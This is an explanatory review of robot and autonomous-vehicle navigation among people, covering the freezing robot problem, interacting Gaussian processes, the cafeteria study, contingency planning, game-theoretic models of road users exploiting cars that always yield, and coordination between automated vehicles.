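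When a row of people walks shoulder to shoulder towards the robot, an exact forecast of their paths contains no opening, so the best path is a long detour round the end of the row. Yet in pedestrian tracks that Trautman and Patel reproduce, people in such a group moved apart to let through someone walking the other way.

The argument uses "perfect" in an unusual sense. The inequality holds only if $Y$ stays the same whatever the robot does, so the forecast is perfect for a crowd that ignores the robot. Real people would make an opening if the robot moved towards them, so a forecast of what they will do depends on the robot's path, and nobody can make it before choosing that path. The argument shows that a passive model can represent a passable crowd as impassable, however accurate its individual forecasts are.

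It also assumes that the crowd is dense and that waiting means a long delay. With few people about, the right-hand side is low and a better forecast solves the problem. If the row will pass in ten seconds, a robot with a perfect forecast can wait and then go. It stays frozen only where the stream never breaks, as in a rush-hour lane. *Core Challenges of Social Robot Navigation* (2021), a survey, warns against concluding that the problem arises only above some crowd density, since a robot that ignores people's responses may swerve or stop unnecessarily for a single person nearby.

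Trautman and Krause rejected the fix of forecasting the crowd separately for each robot path and assuming that everyone gives way. This treats the robot as if it controlled the crowd, which would make the robot overaggressive and possibly dangerous. Their objection is to the assumption that everyone gives way. A forecast can depend on the robot's path and still predict that some people will keep walking.

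Later work on crowds largely accepts that a planner has to model how people respond to it. *Move Beyond Trajectories* (2021) calls this necessary for avoiding freezing. But *Human Robot Pacing Mismatch* (2024) points out that a robot can predict responses and still freeze if its model fixes people's preferences before the encounter. For instance, a pedestrian's preferred path in open space poorly predicts what they will accept when they meet a robot in a doorway.

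### Interacting Gaussian processes

Trautman and Krause's solution was to treat the robot as a member of the crowd and forecast everyone's movements together. Their model starts with a separate forecast for each agent. Each forecast is a Gaussian process, a probability distribution over whole curves. Its mean curve gives the expected path, and its covariance function sets how far and how smoothly the real path may stray from it. In *Robot Navigation in Dense Human Crowds* (2013), Trautman, Ma and colleagues fitted these forecasts to recorded tracks of people and to the robot's own motion data.

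The model then multiplies the separate forecasts by a term $\psi$ that makes near-collisions unlikely:

$$p(f^R,f^1,\dots,f^n\mid z)=\frac{1}{Z}\;\psi(f^R,f^1,\dots,f^n)\prod_{i\in\{R,1,\dots,n\}}p(f^i\mid z^i),$$

$$\psi=\prod_{i<j}\ \prod_{\tau}\Bigl(1-\alpha\,e^{-|f^i(\tau)-f^j(\tau)|/2h^2}\Bigr).$$

Here $f^R$ is the robot's path, $f^1$ to $f^n$ are the paths of $n$ people, $z$ is what the sensors have observed, and $Z$ scales the total probability to one. The second line has one factor for each pair of agents at each time step $\tau$. In each factor, $\alpha$, between zero and one, sets the strength of the effect, and $h$ sets the safety margin. With $\alpha=1$ and $2h^2$ equal to half a metre, for example, the factor is zero for two agents in the same place, 0.63 when they are half a metre apart and 0.98 at two metres.

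The software plans by looking for the most probable combination of paths. The robot takes the first step of its path in that combination, then replans. With the row of people ahead, the combination in which everyone keeps going straight has almost no probability, because $\psi$ is close to zero there. A long detour avoids a collision but is improbable because the robot's goal is straight ahead. The best combination may well be one in which the robot keeps going and two people each move slightly aside.

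Hagedorn and colleagues classify the method as a joint system, meaning it relies on people to follow the paths the software picks for them. Trautman and colleagues acknowledge that the method assumes its forecast is correct, and that this assumption is presumably false.

The model also treats a wide forecast of a person's movement as willingness to make room, but the forecast may be wide only because the software cannot predict where the person is going. Trautman and Patel concede in their presentation of the work that width is a crude measure of flexibility, partly because it makes passing on the left exactly as acceptable as passing on the right.

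### The cafeteria study

Trautman and colleagues tested whether people would make room for a robot in a student cafeteria at Caltech. The robot had to travel six metres through lunchtime crowds in a 20-square-metre area between the food and drink stations. The researchers didn't tell diners how to behave, though signs at the doors warned them about the robot and the filming. Three pairs of overhead cameras tracked people, and the software received only the five tracks most relevant to a collision. Diners hardly noticed the first version, so the researchers gave the robot a sun hat, a tablet for a face and roughly the bulk of a human torso.

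Over about three months, the researchers attempted around 800 runs and collected 488. They compared two cooperative versions of interacting Gaussian processes with a noncooperative planner, a simple reactive planner and human operators using a remote control. The better cooperative version allowed each person several possible goals, such as the pizza counter. The noncooperative planner used the same kind of forecast but left out the interaction term.

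A run counted as unsafe if an operator had to stop the robot. The operator was to stop it when it came within a metre of a person and neither was making progress towards avoiding the other.

| Planner | Unsafe runs | Share unsafe | Share if crowds had been as dense as in the noncooperative runs |
|---|---|---|---|
| Noncooperative | 80 of 126 | 63% | 63% |
| Interacting Gaussian processes, one goal per person | 25 of 89 | 28% | about 42% |
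| Interacting Gaussian processes, several goals | 21 of 108 | 19% | about 32% |

The noncooperative planner was therefore unsafe more than three times as often as the best cooperative one, the figure that later papers repeat. But the planners did not face equally dense crowds. More than a third of the simpler cooperative planner's runs were in crowds so thin that no run was unsafe, compared with fewer than a tenth of the noncooperative planner's runs. The last column adjusts for this by applying each planner's failure rate at each density to the noncooperative planner's mix of crowds. After this adjustment, the noncooperative planner was unsafe about twice as often as the best cooperative one. The cooperative planner's advantage is still large, though some of the rates come from only a handful of runs.

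The noncooperative robot failed mostly because of how it avoided people. When it had no clear path through them, it crept along the walls, but it could not steer precisely enough to do that safely. Leaving out people's responses thus made the robot more dangerous as well as slower. All the planners failed consistently above 0.8 people per square metre, a density at which human operators also found steering extremely hard.

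The reactive planner was safe by design, but above 0.55 people per square metre it stopped moving forward and in effect waited for the crowd to thin out. It chose a speed ten times a second using forecasts of the next half second, much like a common technique called the dynamic window approach. The researchers had deliberately restricted it to driving in a straight line, so its failure is weaker evidence of the effect of leaving out responses than the comparison in the table.

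The study has other limitations. The reactive planner's top speed was 0.3 metres a second, about a quarter of walking pace, and the robot could stop from full speed in half a second. An operator stayed within a few metres for safety, and Trautman and colleagues think this probably influenced the crowd. The robot also relied on the overhead cameras. *Frozone* (2020) notes that early methods tested with fixed cameras or in simulation leave out practical problems such as losing sensor data as the robot moves.

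In 2020 Trautman and Patel ran a different test on recordings of pedestrians, removing one person at a time and giving the robot that person's start and goal. In 181 short runs, the full version of their newer cooperative planner came within 21 centimetres of somebody 5 per cent of the time, against 24 per cent for a dynamic-window planner. But the recorded people could not react to the robot, and may already have made room for the person it replaced. An earlier cooperative method had no collisions in a crowd simulator but was unsafe in 17 per cent of runs on the recordings. Trautman and Patel attributed the difference to simulated people giving way too easily.

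*NavThinker* (2026) reports that many crowd-navigation methods for robots still train the predictor separately and give its output to the planner as a fixed input. It also reports that purely reactive methods make robots freeze or oscillate in dense crowds.

### From pedestrians to cars

The failure rates from the cafeteria do not transfer to roads, where higher speeds make it far more dangerous to expect someone to make room and be wrong. Traffic rules also settle many encounters that pedestrians have to negotiate.

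The argument about perfect forecasts applies even more strongly to cars, because lanes restrict where they can go. A robot in a cafeteria can go round a row of people, but a car at the end of a slip road has no other route. In the earlier merge example, an exact forecast that the rear driver would hold speed made the merge infeasible. Trautman and Patel suggest, in what they admit is an overgeneralisation, that developers of automated cars avoided models in which other drivers respond until about 2017, partly because such models make the computation non-convex, and adopted them after finding that merging required them.

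### Contingency planning

The main reply to Trautman and Krause is that planners may only need to handle uncertainty better. The cafeteria study does not rule this out, because its noncooperative planner replanned constantly but never planned for what it might learn later. A contingency planner does. It prepares a shared first stretch, called the trunk, and then a separate branch for each forecast. Zheng, Zhang and colleagues (2026), in *Contingency Planning for Safety-Critical Autonomous Vehicles*, a review, write the problem in roughly this form:

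$$\min_{u}\ \sum_b w_b\Bigl(\sum_{k=0}^{N-1} c(x^b_k,u^b_k)+V(x^b_N)\Bigr)\quad\text{subject to}\quad u^b_k=u^{b'}_k\ \ \text{for } k<\tau(b,b').$$

Each branch $b$ has its own states $x^b_k$ and control inputs $u^b_k$, and must satisfy the collision constraints for its own forecast. The weight $w_b$ is usually the probability of that forecast, and $V$ is the cost of the branch's final state. The condition on the right requires branches $b$ and $b'$ to use the same control inputs until time $\tau(b,b')$, when the vehicle can tell their forecasts apart, so that the planner doesn't use information it does not have yet.

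Suppose the ego vehicle is 30 metres from a junction, travelling at 10 m/s, and another driver will either cross its path or turn off before reaching it. A single plan that is safe in both cases has to end in a stop, and the gentlest way to stop is to start braking now, at about 1.7 m/s². But if the ego vehicle can comfortably brake at 3 m/s², it needs only 17 metres to stop, so a contingency planner can keep its speed for another 1.3 seconds and still be able to stop in time. If the other driver turns off during those 1.3 seconds, the ego vehicle won't have slowed at all, whereas the single plan would have slowed it by over 2 m/s.

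Branching too early can be dangerous, because the plan then depends on knowing what the other driver is doing before that information is available. Branching only at the end of the plan leaves a single plan for every case. Zheng and colleagues describe planners that delay branching until the forecasts differ by a set statistical measure, and others that compute the last moment at which every branch still has a safe continuation.

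Contingency planning works particularly well for hidden vehicles. *Hope for the Best, Prepare for the Worst* (Nyberg, Gautier and Tumova, 2026) combines a hopeful branch, in which no vehicle emerges from behind an obstruction, with fallbacks for everything that a hidden but law-abiding road user could do. As the ego vehicle moves forward and sees more empty road, the planner can rule out places where a vehicle could have been. It can then drive less cautiously and still guarantee that it won't collide with such road users. Treating hidden vehicles as passive does little harm here, since a driver who cannot see the ego vehicle cannot respond to it.

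Leaving out the other driver's response harms the vehicle's own driving much more when that driver is watching. Zheng and colleagues report that contingency planners based on several forecasts typically use forecasts that do not react to the ego vehicle. Rhinehart and colleagues call this passive contingency. Trautman and Krause's inequality also covers these planners, because the rule $\pi$ may respond to anything the vehicle observes later. If the forecast is exact, the vehicle has nothing left to learn and the tree has only one branch. Contingency planning can make up for not knowing what others will do, but not for ignoring the vehicle's influence on them.

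A planner that leaves out the response can include the right branch in its tree but give it the wrong probability. Suppose that merging now would save the ego vehicle six seconds, and that the forecast gives a 10 per cent chance that the driver behind will make room. The ego vehicle can stay in the middle of its lane and watch for a gap, or it can indicate and edge over, which loses half a second. Both plans keep a safe fallback. If the planner uses 10 per cent for both, staying put saves $0.1\times6=0.6$ seconds on average and edging over saves $0.6-0.5=0.1$, so the planner stays put. If edging over would in fact raise the chance to 60 per cent, it would save $0.6\times6-0.5=3.1$ seconds on average.

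Zheng and colleagues note that edging over may also make the branches distinguishable sooner. A planner with fixed forecasts does not count this benefit either.

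## Do people take advantage of a vehicle that always gives way?

An autonomous car affects other road users even when its planner does not model that effect. People who often meet the same kind of car learn how it behaves, and if it always gives way to them, they may stop giving way to it. This prediction rests mostly on a simple game-theory model, and the evidence from simulators and roads is more mixed.

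### The game of chicken

In the game of chicken, two drivers each want to go first, but both do worst if neither gives way. Suppose the ego vehicle and another car reach a junction at the same moment, and neither has priority. The table shows the payoffs, with the ego vehicle's first. A payoff of −1 represents a short wait.

| | Other driver goes | Other driver yields |
|---|---|---|
| **Ego vehicle goes** | −100, −100 | 0, −1 |
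| **Ego vehicle yields** | −1, 0 | −2, −2 |

If both cars go, they crash. If both yield, they wait for each other, and each loses more time than it would by letting the other through. The game has two pure-strategy Nash equilibria. In each, one car goes and the other yields, but the payoffs don't determine which car goes.

Let $p$ be the probability that the ego vehicle goes. On average, the other driver gets $-100p$ from going and $-p-2(1-p)=p-2$ from yielding. The two are equal when

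$$-100p=p-2,\qquad\text{so}\qquad p=\tfrac{2}{101}\approx 2\%.$$

The other driver does better by going only if the chance $p$ that the car goes is below about 2 per cent. A car that never goes has $p=0$, so drivers who know this will always go ahead of it. If the car has a 3 per cent chance of going, the other driver does better by yielding, because the average loss is 1.97 from yielding and 3 from going. The threshold falls as the crash gets worse. If the loss from a crash is $C$, the threshold is $2/(C+1)$, which is about two in a million when $C$ is a million.

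This calculation assumes that both drivers choose at once, but in traffic each can watch what the other does. Suppose the ego vehicle goes whenever the other driver yields, but fails to yield with probability $q$ when the other driver goes. The other driver's expected loss is then $100q$ from going and 1 from yielding, so yielding is better whenever $q$ is above 1 per cent. The failure need not be deliberate, because pulling out on a human driver who isn't looking one time in a hundred is as dangerous as pulling out on one who refuses to brake one time in a hundred. If automation removes inattention, as it is meant to, it also removes this deterrent.

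A planner that treats other vehicles as passive gives way only when it forecasts a conflict at the junction, but another driver can change that forecast. Suppose both cars are 30 metres from the crossing at 10 m/s, and the other driver speeds up to 12 m/s. A constant-velocity forecast now has that car arriving after about 2.5 seconds instead of 3, so the ego vehicle slows to let it through. The other driver has risked very little, since braking at 4 m/s² would still stop their car within 18 metres. The acceleration may be a bluff that the driver would drop if the ego vehicle kept going, but a fixed forecast cannot account for that possibility.

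### Pedestrians and cars that always stop

*Pedestrians, Autonomous Vehicles, and Cities* (Millard-Ball, 2018) applies the game of chicken to pedestrian crossings and suggests that pedestrians will be able to behave with impunity, because automated cars will avoid risk. An earlier summary of the work, *Playing Chicken with Autonomous Vehicles* (2016), explains that pedestrians on most streets today give way to cars even where they have priority, because they have far more to lose in a collision and cannot rule out that the driver is drunk or distracted. With an automated car, they can rule this out, and they even gain a reason to act unpredictably, since stepping off the kerb may be enough to make the car slow down.

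Millard-Ball expects automated cars to be slow in dense city centres as a result, and some people to walk or cycle instead. A city could put up fences, remove crossings and enforce jaywalking laws. It could also accept the change and hand some streets over to pedestrians.

This thought experiment about a city full of automated cars depends on two conditions. First, the car must have room to stop. At 50 km/h, a car that brakes at 8 m/s² needs 12 metres, so nobody can safely step out 10 metres in front of it, however cautious its software. Second, people must be able to tell which cars are automated. According to The Drive's *Pedestrians could bully self driving cars into traffic jam hell*, Millard-Ball's paper acknowledges that this will be difficult while automated cars are still being introduced, and that people may therefore wait until they are sure a car has seen them.

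### Sequential chicken

Road users approaching a junction adjust to each other over several seconds. *When Should the Chicken Cross the Road?* (Fox, Camara, Markkula and colleagues, 2018) models this as a series of small games of chicken. Two road users approach the same point along a line of squares. Each turn, both secretly choose whether to move one or two squares, then move at the same time. They can't swerve, and each observes only the other's position. Each loses a fixed amount for every turn the journey takes and a much larger amount in a crash. These amounts are the same for both, and both know this.

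Let $v_{y,x,t}$ be the pair of payoffs that the players can expect at turn $t$, when they are $y$ and $x$ squares from the crossing point. Then

$$v_{y,x,t}=V\begin{pmatrix} v_{y-1,x-1,t+1} & v_{y-1,x-2,t+1}\\ v_{y-2,x-1,t+1} & v_{y-2,x-2,t+1}\end{pmatrix},$$

where the rows are one player's speeds, the columns are the other's, and $V$ means solving the small game in the brackets. A computer can start from the positions where the encounter is over and work backwards to the best strategy at every earlier one.

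Fox and colleagues found that the best strategies for both players must leave some chance of a collision. Camara, Romano and colleagues (2018) explain in *Empirical game theory of pedestrian interaction for autonomous vehicles* that this is because a player can exploit an opponent whose next move is certain. A vehicle that poses no credible threat of collision makes no progress.

That conclusion depends heavily on the model's assumptions. Neither player can stop, so if both hang back, they stay level and keep getting closer to a crash. Camara and colleagues remark that two polite road users can also be almost as dangerous as two dominant ones in real traffic. The players are also identical, with no rule about who goes first. A give-way sign or a priority-to-the-right rule selects one of the two equilibria in which neither player acts at random, and if both drivers follow the rule, neither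 has to threaten the other. Fox and colleagues limit the result to encounters in which position is the only signal, and suggest that other signals could reduce the risk.

The player who would be hurt more by a crash yields more often, according to *Unfreezing autonomous vehicles with game theory, proxemics, and trust* (2022), a review of this line of work. This fits how pedestrians treat cars today. Camara and colleagues suggest milder threats than a crash, such as sounding a horn at pedestrians who get in the way or spraying them with water.

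They also had 16 people play the model as a board game in pairs, starting ten squares from the junction. In half of the games, the first player across won two chocolates and the second won one, while a collision left both with none. The players cared more about saving time than about avoiding crashes, and they crashed more often when chocolate was at stake. Camara and colleagues note that on real roads a crash is usually millions of times worse than an extra second of travel. They present the experiment as a demonstration of how to estimate people's payoffs, and its results don't show how people drive.

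### Simulators and test roads

*Characterizing Driver Interactions with Autonomous Vehicles via Response Maps* (Broaddus, DiPirro and colleagues, 2026) provides a better test because it analyses data from 50 New York drivers in a virtual-reality simulator. Each driver met an automated car at a four-way junction with yield signs, and the software matched the car's approach speed to the driver's so that both arrived at about the same time. One version of the car always yielded, one never did, and one used a neural network trained on encounters between human drivers. Adding up the published counts by who had priority shows how often the human driver crossed first.

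| Who had priority | Car always yields | Car imitates human drivers | Car never yields |
|---|---|---|---|
| Automated car | 54 of 75 (72%) | 34 of 75 (45%) | 3 of 71 (4%) |
| Unclear | 36 of 49 (73%) | 30 of 50 (60%) | 3 of 50 (6%) |
| Human driver | 61 of 75 (81%) | 52 of 75 (69%) | 4 of 74 (5%) |

The top row is the most relevant to exploitation. When the automated car had priority, drivers went ahead of the always-yielding version in 72 per cent of trials, compared with 45 per cent for the version that imitated people. Some of this difference follows from the programming, because a car that always yields leaves the junction open, and a driver who then goes may be accepting the right of way rather than taking advantage of the car. The figures for the never-yielding car are low for a similar reason, since it usually reached the junction and kept going.

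*Socially Adaptive Autonomous Vehicles* (2025), which collected the data, found that drivers had better experiences with the car that responded to them than with either car that followed a fixed rule. Drivers went first more often when they met the always-yielding car, but this evidently did not make the encounter more pleasant.

Soni, Reddy and colleagues (2022), in *Behavioral adaptations of human drivers interacting with automated vehicles*, tested drivers on a quiet road in the Netherlands. The 18 participants, all men, drove their own cars and met a Toyota Prius that a professional driver controlled throughout. In six of the nine measured runs, the Prius carried a fake lidar and a "Self-driving" sticker, and the driver held the bottom of the steering wheel to hide his hands. As the Prius approached at 40 km/h, participants signalled by hand the last moment they would pull out in front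 of it.

Participants chose significantly smaller gaps when the car looked automated ($p=0.001$). The gaps shrank further after some participants read that the car was cautious and good at predicting others ($p=0.042$), while a warning that it could miss things made no significant difference. Participants also left less distance when they pulled back in after overtaking the apparently automated car. But they followed it no more closely than the ordinary car ($p=0.722$). Half kept a longer distance behind it and half a shorter one.

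Nobody in this test actually pulled out, so the smaller gaps show what people thought they could get away with when they faced no risk. The participants were also mostly highly educated, and two-thirds worked in science or engineering.

The earlier experiments that Soni and colleagues summarise were also fairly small, with 9 to 51 participants. In a German simulator study, 17 drivers were more likely to accept a gap in front of an automated car when they were short of time. In a Chinese road test with ten drivers, those who believed in the technology followed an automated car closely, sceptics hung back, and the rest drove as usual. A British pilot by TRL, a transport research organisation, found almost no effect. A few participants said they felt more confident about pulling out in front of the automated car, but most judged by the size of the gap and whether it seemed safe.

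### Ordinary traffic

The clearest null result comes from a study on Maryland motorways for the US road-safety agency. *Conventional Vehicle Driver and Automated Driving System-Equipped Vehicle Interactions* (Jenness, Benedick and colleagues, 2026) describes 48 trips that researchers made in 2019 in a Cadillac with a driver-assistance system. The car looked ordinary on a third of the trips. On the others it had "self-driving" signs, a pod on the roof and a lit panel that showed whether the automation was on or off.

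Of 1,300 vehicles that moved into the lane ahead of the Cadillac, 168 left a gap of less than 0.6 seconds, which the researchers counted as a cut-in. Of 2,123 vehicles that followed it, 252 tailgated, staying less than a second behind for at least 20 seconds. Neither rate differed significantly between the marked and unmarked car. Drivers were less likely to tailgate when the sign said that the automation was on than when it said that it was off.

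Other drivers did notice the signs. They took about 4.5 seconds to pass the unmarked car and between 5.5 and 6 to pass the marked one. While passing, 4.8 per cent moved a lane further away from the marked car, against 2.5 per cent for the unmarked one. Curiosity may explain the slow passes better than caution, since many drivers stared and some people took photographs. No company was testing automated cars in the area at the time, so local drivers had not had a chance to learn how such cars behave. With only 168 cut-ins, the study could have missed a modest difference.

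Alhuraish, Wang and Zhou (2026), in *Cut-In Gap Acceptance Toward Autonomous vs. Human-Driven Vehicles*, used recordings that Waymo's automated vehicles had made on public roads. They found 706 cases of a human driver cutting in ahead of the Waymo car and 3,172 ahead of another human-driven vehicle nearby. The median gap was 7.58 metres in front of the Waymo car and 9.57 metres in front of the human-driven vehicles. The difference is small (less than a quarter of a standard deviation, $d=-0.224$), but it remained when Alhuraish and colleagues compared only vehicles travelling at similar speeds.

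Drivers may be exploiting a car they expect to give way, or they may have learned that it brakes smoothly and reliably and adjusted what they consider safe. The most dangerous cut-ins were rarer in front of the Waymo car, where 9.1 per cent of gaps were under five metres, against 14.4 per cent for the other vehicles.

These recordings don't show what drivers intended, and the comparison has other weaknesses. Alhuraish and colleagues acknowledge that the Waymo car keeps a longer distance from the vehicle in front, which may itself create room for others to cut in. They also treat the higher speed of the vehicles cutting in as a sign that drivers expected the automated car to make way, but a harmless explanation fits at least as well. A car that is pulling away needs less room, and in 91 per cent of the cases involving the Waymo car, the distance between the two vehicles was not shrinking when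 the other driver crossed into the lane.

### Robotaxis

People in many American cities can now learn from experience how automated cars behave. Broaddus and colleagues cite Waymo's own figure of 400,000 trips a week in six metropolitan areas. The Star's *Waymo is growing faster than ever. So are its glitches* (2026) reports that the company was deploying cars in 15 cities by August 2026, and that the cars kept running into situations they were not prepared for.

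The most direct report of exploitation concerns a much slower vehicle, an automated minibus on trial for several weeks in La Rochelle in France and Trikala in Greece. Camara and colleagues write that once local people had learned that it would stop for any obstacle, pedestrians and drivers regularly pushed in front of it. Some pedestrians did so for fun while commuters sat on board. Camara and colleagues were passing on another team's unpublished findings and give no counts, so their account doesn't show how often this happened.

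Automated cars can also lose time without anyone exploiting them. Press accounts described early test cars getting stuck at four-way stops. Broaddus and colleagues cite 2023 research that documented some automated cars failing to go after another road user had yielded to them, and others failing to yield when they should have. In the first case both sides have yielded, which in the game of chicken is the outcome where each loses 2.

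Journalists reported in 2025 and 2026 that Waymo's cars had become more assertive, but this doesn't show whether other people now treat the cars differently. Testing that would require counts of cut-ins and forced stops from before and after the change. The recordings that Alhuraish and colleagues used can't provide this comparison because they come from a dataset that Waymo introduced in 2021.

A car can also err by going when it should give way. Hogan reports in *Waymo Is Recalling Its Robotaxis* (2026) that California regulators banned Waymo's robotaxis from the state's freeways in November 2026, after incidents that included a car trying to drive past a rolling police roadblock. Later that month, Waymo recalled its software over problems with closed freeway lanes and with junctions where police direct traffic by hand. These failures may be unrelated to assertive driving, but they show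 how quickly a company can lose access to roads if its cars don't yield when they should.

### What limits exploitation, and what yielding costs

Other road users are less likely to exploit a car if they are unsure what it will do. *Characterizing Lane-Changing Behavior in Mixed Traffic* (2025) describes a field experiment in which drivers treated an automated car differently only when they could see that it was automated. An operator could therefore try to prevent exploitation by making its cars look ordinary, but pedestrians might then wait for cars that would have stopped for them.

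Courtesy and habit matter too. In 21 of the 75 simulator trials in which an always-yielding car had priority, the human driver let it go first, although the driver would have lost nothing by going. Drivers also have a legal reason to hold back, because anyone who forces their way through against the priority rules may be to blame for a crash. Automated cars carry cameras, so an illegal manoeuvre in front of one leaves evidence. This may well deter people, but none of these studies measured whether it does.

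Always giving way may also delay a car less than it seems to. In the game of chicken, a car that always yields to a driver who always goes loses 1 unit per contest. If the two took turns, each would lose 0.5 on average. If each went with 2 per cent probability, which leaves the other indifferent between going and yielding, both would nearly always yield, and each would lose 1.98 on average. Being exploited is therefore better for the car than this standoff. If a unit is five seconds and a trip has ten such contests, always yielding adds 50 seconds to the trip, 25 more than taking turns would. The total delay is the same whichever car goes first, so exploitation mainly moves the delay from one driver to another.

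This arithmetic does not hold when the contests never stop. If each pedestrian takes five seconds to cross and a new one steps out every four, a car that always yields never moves. Crosato, Tian and colleagues (2023) warn in *Social Interaction-Aware Dynamical Models and Decision-Making for Autonomous Vehicles* that unnecessary stops at junctions might also cause rear-end collisions. Jenness and colleagues mention early indications that other vehicles rear-end automated cars more often, perhaps because human drivers do not expect such law-abiding driving.

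No company could openly program its cars to hit one person in a million as a deterrent, and Responsibility-Sensitive Safety would forbid it, because it requires a car to brake even for someone who has wrongly taken priority. But a car can be assertive without threatening anyone. When it has priority, it can move off promptly and hold a steady speed while everyone still has room to stop, and brake if the other driver doesn't yield. The other driver sees that the car is already moving, so their best response is to yield.

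## What happens when several automated vehicles each treat the others as fixed?

A human driver who sees an automated car move off can decide to wait, even if the car's planner did not account for that response. If the other vehicle's planner also treats surrounding vehicles as passive, both vehicles may adjust at the same moment, each relying on a forecast that the other's adjustment makes wrong.

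### Two cars at a narrow passage

Two identical cars approach opposite ends of a 20-metre stretch of road where parked vehicles leave room for only one car. Each car's planner predicts that the other car will keep a constant velocity, and makes its own car wait if the other would reach the stretch before its own car could clear it. The cars arrive at the same time, so each planner predicts that the other car will drive in, and both cars stop 10 metres short.

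Both cars are now stationary, so each planner forecasts that the other car will stay still. The passage seems free, and both cars set off, accelerating at 1 m/s². After 1.4 seconds, each is moving at 1.4 m/s and would reach the passage in another 6.3 seconds, just as the other car was clearing it, so both planners brake. At 2 m/s² the cars stop within 0.7 seconds, 1.5 metres from where they set off, and each planner again forecasts that the other car will stay still. The next start lasts only 1.2 seconds, because the closer a car is to the passage, the less speed it needs before the other planner forecasts that it will enter. The cars creep forward in shorter and shorter starts, and neither gets through.

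A better predictor would not help if it gave both planners the same definite answer. If it predicts that the other car will go, both cars wait, and if it predicts that the other car will wait, both go. Either way, the prediction is wrong about both cars.

Small differences in timing can end the standoff. If one car in the example sets off half a second before the other, the later car brakes first and the earlier one carries on. Identical cars are especially prone to a standoff because their software tends to react in the same way at the same time. Käfer and colleagues avoid the problem in their motorway game by having the vehicles replan in turn, but nobody sets the order for cars on a real road.

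### Sharing the avoidance

Robotics researchers ran into the same problem with robots that swerve round each other. Many of these robots use velocity obstacles. For two disc-shaped robots at positions $p_i$ and $p_j$, with radii $r_i$ and $r_j$, the velocity obstacle is the set

$$VO=\bigl\{\,v\ :\ \lVert (p_j-p_i)-t\,v\rVert<r_i+r_j\ \text{ for some } t\in[0,\tau]\,\bigr\},$$

where $v=v_i-v_j$ is the velocity of robot $i$ relative to robot $j$. If the relative velocity is in this set and neither robot changes course, they collide within $\tau$ seconds. Robot $i$ therefore picks a velocity that takes it out of the set, on the assumption that robot $j$ keeps its own.

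When two robots that each treat the other as fixed meet head-on, both swerve. At the next step, each may no longer detect an imminent collision, so both turn back and the danger returns, as *Multi-Agent Obstacle Avoidance using Velocity Obstacles and Control Barrier Functions* (2024) explains. According to *NH-TTC* (2019), which presents a collision-avoidance method for robots, the resulting jerky motion continues until the two have passed each other.

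Van den Berg, Lin and Manocha proposed an early fix in *Reciprocal Velocity Obstacles for Real-Time Multi-Agent Navigation* (2008). They note that the original concept was meant for obstacles that move passively. In their version, each robot assumes that the other reasons about collisions in a similar way, so it makes only half of the correction itself. They show that this keeps the robots safe and stops the oscillation without requiring them to communicate.

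Suppose two robots must change their relative velocity by at least 0.6 m/s sideways to avoid a collision. With ordinary velocity obstacles, each robot swerves by 0.6 m/s, so together they make twice the change they need. Each then detects that the other's swerve is enough and turns back. If each swerves by 0.3 m/s instead, the two changes add up to 0.6 m/s, and neither robot can turn back without causing a collision. A later version, optimal reciprocal collision avoidance, uses this rule directly. *3-D Reciprocal Collision Avoidance on Physical Quadrotor Helicopters with On-Board Sensing* (2014) describes it as requiring each robot to make at least half of the smallest sufficient change.

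The repair works only if all the robots follow the same rule. *Improved Obstacle Avoidance for Autonomous Robots with ORCA-FLC* (2025) notes that the shares can be unequal, but they must add up to the full correction. Two robots that each take 30 per cent make only 60 per cent of it. *Velocity Obstacle for Polytopic Collision Avoidance for Distributed Multi-robot Systems* (2023) calls the method unsuitable for avoiding obstacles that do not react. *NH-TTC* reaches a more favourable conclusion, because a robot that makes half of the remaining correction at each time step soon reaches a safe course by itself. In the example, its swerve would be 0.3 m/s, then 0.45, then 0.525. This takes a few time steps, which the robot may not have if the obstacle is already close.

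The robots also have to choose matching sides, like two people in a corridor who each step to their own right. When they don't, they can get stuck in what roboticists call a reciprocal dance. *The Hybrid Reciprocal Velocity Obstacle*, by Snape, van den Berg and colleagues, reduces this by making the rule asymmetric, so that a robot passing on the wrong side has to do all the avoiding.

None of this works in a narrow passage, where there is no room to swerve and one car has to go first. If each car slows down half as much as one would have to alone, they still arrive together.

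### Choosing between two equilibria

At the passage, either car going first while the other yields is a Nash equilibrium, as in the game of chicken. A planner cannot compute its best response without information about which equilibrium the other car is heading for, and careful planning by both cars does not supply it. Game theorists call this the equilibrium-selection problem.

Game theorists have proposed several criteria for choosing between equilibria. Payoff dominance selects the equilibrium that is better for everyone, but when two cars meet at a narrow passage, each does better by going first, so neither equilibrium is better for both. Risk dominance selects the action that is safer for an agent unsure of what the other will do. It would select the same action for two identical cars in mirrored positions, so it cannot determine which should go first and which should yield.

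Engineers often arrange coordination in advance by assigning a leader, setting a priority rule or training the vehicles together. Qi, Sun and colleagues (2026) object in *Opinion-Guided Layered Strategies for Decentralized Coordination* that vehicles on the road meet at random. A car trained with one partner may meet a car of another design, and two cars programmed to lead will both try to lead. A right-hand-priority rule fails if the other vehicle does not follow it. Random disturbances can break a tie, but without any guarantee, and they may violate safety limits.

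### Letting small differences decide

Qi and colleagues propose that a car keep both equilibria open and choose between them during the encounter. Each car stores a number $z$, which they call its opinion. A positive value might stand for going first and a negative one for pulling aside. In a conflict where the cars need opposite roles, the opinions change according to

$$\dot z_1=-d\,z_1+\rho\tanh\bigl(\kappa(z_1-z_2)\bigr),\qquad \dot z_2=-d\,z_2+\rho\tanh\bigl(\kappa(z_2-z_1)\bigr).$$

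The first term pulls each opinion back towards zero, and the second pushes the two opinions apart. While the opinions are nearly equal, their difference grows or shrinks at the rate $2\rho\kappa-d$. If $\rho$ is greater than $d/(2\kappa)$, the undecided state is unstable, and even a slight difference grows until one opinion is positive and the other negative. In Qi and colleagues' simplest example, all three constants equal 3, so a small difference grows a hundredfold in about 0.3 units of time.

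The cars exchange no messages. Each estimates the other's opinion by comparing the other car's motion with the moves that would fit each equilibrium. If the other car slows and turns towards a side lane, for example, the first car's estimate shifts towards "pulling aside" and its own opinion shifts towards going.

The main test was a simulated encounter between two cars that had to swap places in a narrow corridor with a side lane. The software divided the road around the conflict into a three-by-three grid and gave each car five moves: forward, back, left, right and wait. It computed and kept all the equilibria of this game. Qi and colleagues then paired four strategies and ran each pairing 100 times. Two committed a car to its role in one equilibrium, A or B, whatever the other car did. A third gave priority to the car closer to the conflict area. The table shows the percentage of successful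 runs.

| First car | Second car: A | Second car: B | Second car: priority rule | Second car: opinion-guided |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| **A** | 100 | 0 | 52 | 100 |
| **B** | 0 | 100 | 65 | 100 |
| **Priority rule** | 48 | 51 | 76 | 100 |
| **Opinion-guided** | 100 | 100 | 100 | 100 |

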